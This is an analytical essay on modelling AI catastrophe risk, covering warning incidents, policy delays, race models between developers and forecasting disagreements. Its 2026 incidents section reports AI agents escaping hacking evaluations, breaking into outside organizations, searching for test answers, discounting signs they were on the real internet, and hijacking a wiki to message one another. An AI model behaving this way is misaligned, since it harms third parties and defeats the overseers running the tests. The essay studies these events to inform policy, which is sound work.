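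Yudkowsky argues that warning signs from AI will always be ambiguous. Whatever an AI achieves, sceptics can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as people concluded about chess. Experts are also poor judges of how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but the two of them achieved it two years later.

Katja Grace's 2021 reply for the research group AI Impacts disputes that people need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. Concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Scientists came to hold the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA in roughly this way, despite opposition from colleagues. Grace admits that this process isn't obviously good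 enough for AI.

A risk network based on Yudkowsky's view would include an alarm that almost never sounds, while one based on Grace's would show the chance of a response rising with each incident. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about signs that AGI is near, so it does not rule out accidents leading to some regulation, although people can also disagree about what an accident means.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Students leave a university dormitory when the alarm sounds largely because an authority decided long before that everyone must leave. A government could decide in advance which incidents will trigger which actions, which would save time when an incident occurs.

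### How takeoff speed limits the use of a warning

A warning reduces the risk only if an incident occurs, somebody notices it, people interpret it correctly, a government or company responds, and the response works before AI can cause a catastrophe.

The timing is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose visible incidents, meaning ones that occur and that somebody notices, happen at random at an average rate of 0.8 a year. A government needs one year to turn an incident into a working safeguard, so it can use only the incidents that happen at least a year before AI becomes dangerous enough for a catastrophe. If G is the gap in years between the first AI capable of causing such incidents and the first one that dangerous, and D is the policy delay, then

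chance of a usable warning = 1 − e^(−0.8 × (G − D))

The chance is zero if G is smaller than D.

| Gap before dangerous capability | One-year delay | Six-month delay | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 year | 0% | 33% | 52% |
| 2 years | 55% | 70% | 78% |
| 5 years | 96% | 97% | 98% |

With a three-month gap and a one-year delay, even a hundred incidents would come too late. With a five-year gap, the delay hardly matters.

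A forecast of takeoff speed can therefore change the value of every policy that relies on learning from accidents. The modeller needs the whole distribution of gaps rather than only the average. If the gap is equally likely to be two years or three months, the chance of a usable warning is about 28%, but putting the average gap of 13.5 months into the formula gives only 10%. The AI Futures Model's simulated takeoffs range from months to many years, so it is better to calculate the chance separately in each simulated future. The gap may also start before the takeoff that such a model measures, because an AI can cause an alarming incident long before it can automate research.

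Suppose people read 60% of visible incidents correctly, someone responds to half of those, and half of the responses work. Then 15% of visible incidents lead to a working safeguard. With a two-year gap and a one-year delay, these steps lower the chance of getting a working safeguard in time from 55% to 11% if each incident is an independent opportunity, or to 8% if the government would handle all of them well or all of them badly.

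### Accidents in other fields

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that such events rarely change policy alone. They tend to matter when they confirm an existing worry and somebody already has a suitable proposal. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect on policy depends a lot on who is organized to use the event. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes.

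The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that a warning can go unheeded even when someone has understood it. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a mistake similar to the one later made at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Specialists could see what had happened at Davis-Besse, but the incident was harmless and changed little. The frightening accident at Three Mile Island led to a presidential commission, new rules on emergency planning and, within nine months, an industry body that inspected plants.

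These cases also give a rough idea of how long governments take to respond. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify one another quickly of nuclear accidents. The United States took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, although Congress had debated similar bills for years. A delay of a year is therefore plausible for AI, but these cases leave out accidents that changed nothing, so they make governments look more responsive than they are.

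A nuclear warning can also lead a government to speed up its own weapons development. Grace mentions Hiroshima as a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously. Two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet government created a special committee to speed up its own bomb project.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, and that they had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and searched for the test's answers.

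Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company's models had been getting out of their test environments for weeks before the breach and that the company had overlooked or failed to act on several warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI promised closer monitoring and a centralized process for responding to incidents.

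The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

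A fourth case had happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its reading of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real. In September Anthropic withdrew its assessment of the failure. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran the newest model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

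In its September assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done, and it considered the incidents to be more serious cases of known faults. Still, a government that had acted on the July account would have required better-isolated test environments and might have paid less attention to how the models behave when that isolation fails.

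Other incidents came to light in the same months. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also filed a report with the European Commission about a disused German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report was filed, although the law requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

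That makes at least seven incidents in 2026, almost nine times the invented rate of 0.8 a year. One disclosure prompted the search that uncovered four of the others, so the seven are not independent warnings. But if incidents remain this frequent, the chance that one occurs early enough depends almost entirely on whether the gap is longer than the policy delay. In that case, modellers should spend more effort estimating how people interpret and respond to incidents than estimating how often they occur.

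### What the incidents caused

Anthropic's search is the clearest case of cause and effect, because the company says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, and the search began two days later. It is harder to tell what prompted government action.

Two bills reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials order them to do so in an emergency. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors cited the breach. But *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed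 anything.

The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require advanced AI developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. It grew out of a draft that its sponsors published on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In September it was still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

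This is close to what Kingdon described. The breach gave the sponsors a stronger argument for proposals they already had, and it may have affected when they introduced them. In an August interview, Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, argued that further incidents had made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The larger change in US policy came before the breach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI. In June the president ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini,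 2026) reports that the government also imposed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards.

By the autumn, the US government had responded more visibly to a demonstration of ability than to models breaking into real companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the July breach might not prompt regulation by itself, but that it followed other wake-up moments, including Mythos. That fits Grace's account of concern that builds gradually. A network with a single arrow from "incident" to "regulation" would therefore credit the July breach with a change that had begun in April.

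The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The power to demand answers came from an earlier law, the AI Act, and took effect on 2 August. The requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, so the office might have sent some of them even without the breaches.

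In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Even if the investigations opened in December, they would begin more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and any working safeguard would come later still.

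The law may not cover incidents that happen during a developer's internal testing. OpenAI's main model in the breach was an internal one that had never been released, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report incidents applies only once a model is on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, likewise argues that an exemption for testing probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research group, considers it far from clear that the breach qualified.

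The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement came two months after the breach and five months after Mythos, and the timing can't show which mattered more. The channel could help each country learn sooner of incidents in the other, as the 1986 convention was meant to do for nuclear accidents, but only if the company involved has noticed the incident and told its government.

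### Whether warnings make AI safer

The case that warning incidents prompt a response is strongest for the companies. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed, along with monitors that can stop a model during a run. In its trials, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. In a simulated version of one incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the model involved. The incidents don't explain all of that improvement, because the underlying fault was already declining across Anthropic's models. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

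Incidents can also settle arguments. For example, people who disagree about whether a model would attack a real company can learn from a case in which one did. LawAI uses this reasoning to support mandatory reporting, since companies know much more than governments about how their systems fail.

People may get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA engineers came to accept damage to a rocket seal because earlier flights had survived it, until the seal failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. There were some signs of this in 2026. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in published reports on earlier models, and OpenAI let its tests continue after early signs of trouble. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for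 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raised a similar concern when she urged OpenAI to release more details, so that people could learn from the breach "rather than blowing past it". The inquiries and bills of the following months are evidence that governments did not ignore the breach, but they don't show that governments would react as strongly to a tenth such incident.

People can also draw conflicting lessons from the same event. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, saw it as proof that nobody knows how to make such agents fully safe. The security researcher Jake Williams suspected an ordinary failure of OpenAI's controls. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted unrestricted open models, because American models had refused to help his company analyse the attack, so it had turned to a Chinese one. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected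 governments to restrict open models instead. Delangue may well be right about what defenders need, but a government that acted only on his advice would do nothing to stop the next model from escaping.

His experience also tied the breach to the rivalry with China. Andrew Lohn of CSET concluded that US policy should support open models good enough to compete with Chinese ones. Kahn and Forlini add that "our model hacked a company by itself" is partly a boast, which could add to developers' already strong incentives to hurry. The Soviet Union sped up its bomb program after Hiroshima, but Hiroshima had shown the bomb's value as a weapon, and an AI that escapes its owner's control is less attractive to copy. Anthropic's September assessment cited the incidents as a reason to support coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of AI development, though such limits are much harder to accept than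 to support.

Government responses to incidents can also make future warnings less likely. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems for fear of punishment. This could happen in cases like Anthropic's, where two of the victims had noticed nothing and the public would not have found out if the company had kept quiet. In the invented example with a two-year gap, if fear of fines halved the rate of visible incidents to 0.4 a year, the chance of a usable warning would fall from 55% to 33%. Even an instant government response would only bring it back to 55%. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggests the model of product recalls, in which companies have reasons to report defects early and face credible penalties if they fail to act.

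A risk network has to separate a warning incident's effect on risk from the evidence it gives that alignment is hard. In the earlier three-variable network with deployment compelled, the risk is 30% if alignment is hard, 2% if it is easy, and 16% overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning incident has an 80% chance of occurring if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Suppose also that governments respond to half of all incidents, and that a response cuts the risk by 40%.

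| | Chance that alignment is hard | Risk without any response | Risk with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 73% | 22.4% | 17.9% |
| No incident | 22% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Overall | 50% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

In this example, futures with an incident are more than twice as dangerous as futures without one, even though responding to incidents lowers the overall risk. Comparing only the two kinds of future would therefore wrongly suggest that warnings do harm. If some incidents speed up a race, the modeller can add a chance that the risk rises after an incident. Here, the benefit of responding would disappear if responses backfired and raised the risk by 40% as often as good responses cut it by 40%.

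## Race models and how much developers spend on safety

A developer that learns from a warning incident still has to worry that its rivals will not slow down. Race models calculate how much developers spend on safety under that pressure. In Jones's growth model, a single planner picks the safety spending that is best for society, whereas in a race model each developer picks what is best for itself, and all of them can end up worse off.

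### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

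A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, two teams compete, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point wins about one point more often, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains 0.01 × s. It also adds a point of disaster risk to the half of races it would have won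 anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. At a safety level of 80%, the gain is 0.008, so both teams lower their safety. They stop at 50%, where the gain equals the loss. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both kept full safety.

With n teams, this equilibrium is s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for better-informed teams. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

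| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak lowers its safety level to have a chance of winning. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. If its safety level were any higher, the second team would find it worthwhile to win by choosing a lower one. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 therefore means a safety level of only 10%.

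Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, with µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak, reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too.

The result about information depends on the model's details. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually less risky when states' capabilities are public than when they are private. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close.

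Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a promise by the winner to share its profits. When every team knows every team's capability, the risk in the table would fall from 67% to 42% if such a promise cut enmity from 1 to 0.5.

### Copying whoever does better

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers imitate successful rivals instead of calculating their best response to one another, as Armstrong's teams do. Two developers race through W rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step per round. An unsafe one saves that cost and advances v steps, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each round brings some income from products, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Developers can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, starting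 safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference)), where e is now the mathematical constant. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, the probability is 73%. Developers also occasionally change strategy at random, so no strategy disappears permanently.

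If the prize is large and close, the income and costs of each round hardly matter. With v = 1.5, a developer's average payoffs per round are as follows, in units of the prize divided by W:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe, 20% chance of setback | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 60% chance of setback | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe, 90% chance of setback | 0.15 | 0.075 |

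At a 60% risk, a developer earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. But two unsafe developers earn 0.3 each, while two safe ones earn 0.5 each, so regulation helps. At 20%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so enforcing safety lowers their welfare. At 90%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Regulation helps when the risk is between 1 − 1/v, or 33%, and 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. With more than two developers, this range grows, and safe behaviour no longer spreads by itself.

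If the prize is far away, safe strategies mostly win without help. Where individual and collective interests still conflict, developers are too cautious for their collective good, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks.

That advice is hard to apply to catastrophic AI. Welfare in the model means the developers' average payoff. The setback hurts only the developer that took the risk or, in an extension, the other developers. A catastrophe would also hurt everyone outside the race, who would get none of the prize.

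Han and co-authors later added rewards and punishments to their model, and found that punishing unsafe developers can suppress useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem in several scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers on networks. If a few developers have far more connections than the rest, private and collective interests conflict less, and a regulator can influence many developers by targeting a few.

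In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han added private auditors to a race model. Paying auditors only when they catch an unsafe company works badly, because companies adapt to the scrutiny and leave the auditors little reason to improve their methods. They recommend that governments pay auditors by default and withhold payment from those that miss dangers they should have found.

### When safer technology invites more risk

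Robert Trager and several co-authors study the trade-off between safety and performance. At any moment, a developer can choose a more powerful version of a technology or a safer one. Research that makes the powerful version safer also makes it more tempting to choose, an effect called risk compensation.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows how far this can go. Let h be the chance that a project without any precautions ends in disaster, so that the risk is h × (1 − s). In the original model h is 100%. With two teams that know no capabilities, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the equilibrium is:

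| h | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | 100% | 75% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk of disaster | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

A breakthrough that lowers h from 80% to 50% raises the risk from 20% to 50%. Safer technology reduces the risk only once the teams have no precautions left to drop.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same pattern in a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of a shared disaster per attempt. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, both states can hold back, using at most the weaker version until one of them masters the technology. If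 it is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately.

In a hand calculation that uses the draft's other parameters and starts with one state ahead, cutting the powerful version's risk from 25% to 15% raises the total risk over the whole race from about 4% to 16%. At higher enmity, states already deploy more dangerous versions, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

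Such reversals are probably rare. The research group Modeling Cooperation, which built a web app for a related model by Trager and co-authors, considers a rise in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such a rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance, as in the two-team example above, and a particular formula for who wins. Usually risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit. If companies already build the most powerful systems they can, the risk always falls, because they can't trade the extra safety for more power.

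*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when labs race faster in response. With three competing labs, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain. It is therefore more reasonable for a risk network to discount the benefit of better safety technology than to treat the technology as raising risk.

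### Choosing how fast to go

Gan's new paper adds competition to his earlier takeoff model. Each of N identical labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but each lab counts only its own loss. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

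N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the threshold is 0.0825, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. If a common rule binds all the labs, no lab can gain a lead and the threshold is r, or 0.0025.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
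|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, one of which holds back | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an input, since Gan reused the full-speed scenario from the earlier model and chose κ so that the labs would spend 50% on research. The differences between rows are more informative, especially the small benefit when one lab holds back alone. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

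*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that dividing an industry with fixed total resources among more firms raises the risk, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. In the paper's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. A forecast of growing investment is therefore not enough to tell whether that investment will raise or lower the risk.

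Rivals can also restrain each other without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, with no danger while the leading firm stays at or below a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fraction g of top development speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and all-out racing can be one when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, those limits are 0.5 and 1, and either outcome can be an equilibrium when the hazard is between them.

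In that middle range, a modeller can't use a race model to determine which outcome to assume in a risk network, and has to judge whether firms will trust each other enough to settle on restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Openness helps in their model but hurts in Armstrong's, because their firms can respond to a rival that speeds up, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. Gan warns that publication is delayed in practice, and that foreign rivals would also benefit from it.

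*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where the rivalry coefficient ψ plays a role similar to enmity. Any country that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure, and safety falls to its minimum. But the formula leaves out any loss from a catastrophe, so the paper comes close to assuming its conclusion.

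### From computing power to a safety level

Growth and compute-centric models can supply the length of a takeoff, the growth of computing power and, if someone estimates the shares, how much of that power each company has. Suppose two companies spend the same fraction of their computing power on research, but one has twice as much. In Gan's takeoff model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. If the larger company needs 18 months, the smaller one needs about 22, so the lead is 4.1 months. With Gan's κ of 0.075, the larger company's odds of winning the prize are e^(0.075 × 4.1), or 1.36 to 1, which is a 58% chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar curve, in which greater technological uncertainty makes a lead less decisive.

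The same lead can be used in Armstrong's model if it is converted to units of capability. One unit is the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. If that would save a company 12 months (an invented figure), a lead of 4.1 months is 0.34 units. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is then 34% at full enmity and 68% at an enmity of 0.5.

Race models differ on whether a bigger lead makes a race safer. In Armstrong's model, it does when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues found that at high enmity a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a capable laggard gambles on technology it doesn't understand. If it catches up, it can compete at the same level while taking less risk. The arrow from "lead" to "safety investment" therefore needs different probabilities for different levels of enmity.

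Gan's race model will not suit some simulated takeoffs. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium, because each extra month at a dangerous level of capability then adds so much risk. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the problem affects part of the most relevant range. Keeping κ fixed and re-solving for the research share avoids it.

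### Putting the equilibrium into a network

Putting Armstrong's safety level s directly into a risk network that also has a variable for alignment would count the difficulty of alignment twice, because 1 − s is already the entire risk of disaster. The version with h separates the safety level from the difficulty of alignment. Suppose h is 80% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy, that both cases are equally likely, and that there are still two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

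| | Safety if hard | Risk if hard | Safety if easy | Risk if easy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know which it is | 75% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| Teams don't know | 18% | 65% | 18% | 25% | 45% |

Each safety level goes into the network's table for safety investment, and each risk goes into its table for catastrophe. Uninformed teams act on the average h of 55%, which makes them far too careless when alignment is hard. Informed teams are so careful when alignment is hard that the world is safer than when alignment is easy.

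The arrow into safety investment should therefore start from what developers believe about alignment. Most race models leave out this step by assuming that everyone knows the probability of disaster. If h is 80% but both teams believe it is 50%, they take no precautions and the risk is 80% instead of 20%. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a developer that overestimates a rival may also raise the risk by investing too much in capability.

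A policy that sets one variable can also change others. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. If the audits made every lab raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs in Gan's model would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would be 4%. A modeller who fixes safety investment by deleting the arrows into it therefore still has to let the pace of research respond.

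### Unequal rivals, smaller prizes and real players

Many race models give every player the same resources and motives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, along with having only two players and a fixed rate of safety learning. Models with equal players miss some policy problems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and studies what happens when the price of computing power changes. It finds that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably promote safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

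*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that unequal rivals can sometimes make, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for winning are high, whether this bargain can prevent a race depends on how far apart the rivals are.

The single prize is another strong assumption. If customers can easily switch to a later model, finishing first may not be worth much. In Gan's model, reducing the prize from 50% to 25% of the industry's value while keeping κ unchanged lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ raises the risk to 81%. Nobody has measured the prize or κ for the AI industry, so a risk network should give both wide distributions.

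In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 online participants in a two-player game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize but risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

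For a speed advantage of 1.5, the 2019 model predicts that developers switch from unsafe to safe development when the risk reaches about 78%. Participants didn't behave significantly differently in the games with 60% and 90% risk, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model with similar strategies to the results. It reproduced the general pattern best when imitation was weak and random changes were frequent, but under those conditions it is much less able to predict a sharp threshold.

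The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. When a player had just chosen safe and the two were level, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and neither establishes cause and effect. Setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would act if their choices endangered everyone.

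*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models on the same game and reports that their policies were extreme, which suggests they are a poor substitute for human players. A simulation that used them in place of company leaders would probably miss much of the variety in how people respond.

If the experimental pattern holds for companies, safety investment depends on what rivals did recently as well as on the size of the danger. A network that repeats its variables for each year can represent this with an arrow from one company's safety investment to its rival's the next year. One careless company could then start a decline in safety that would not appear in an equilibrium calculated only once.

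## Using forecasters' disagreements to choose where scenarios branch

Any variable in a risk network could become a branching point, an event or decision where a scenario splits into different continuations. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 different scenarios, so a scenario writer has to choose a few variables to branch on. One way to choose is to ask people who disagree about AI risk which near-term events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run several studies of this kind.

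### Two groups that stayed apart

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, estimated the chances of disasters that could threaten humanity. The institute's report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes four stages of discussion over four months. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

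The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about the near future, although superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

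Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move either side. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they recruited 11 people on each side and asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

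| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

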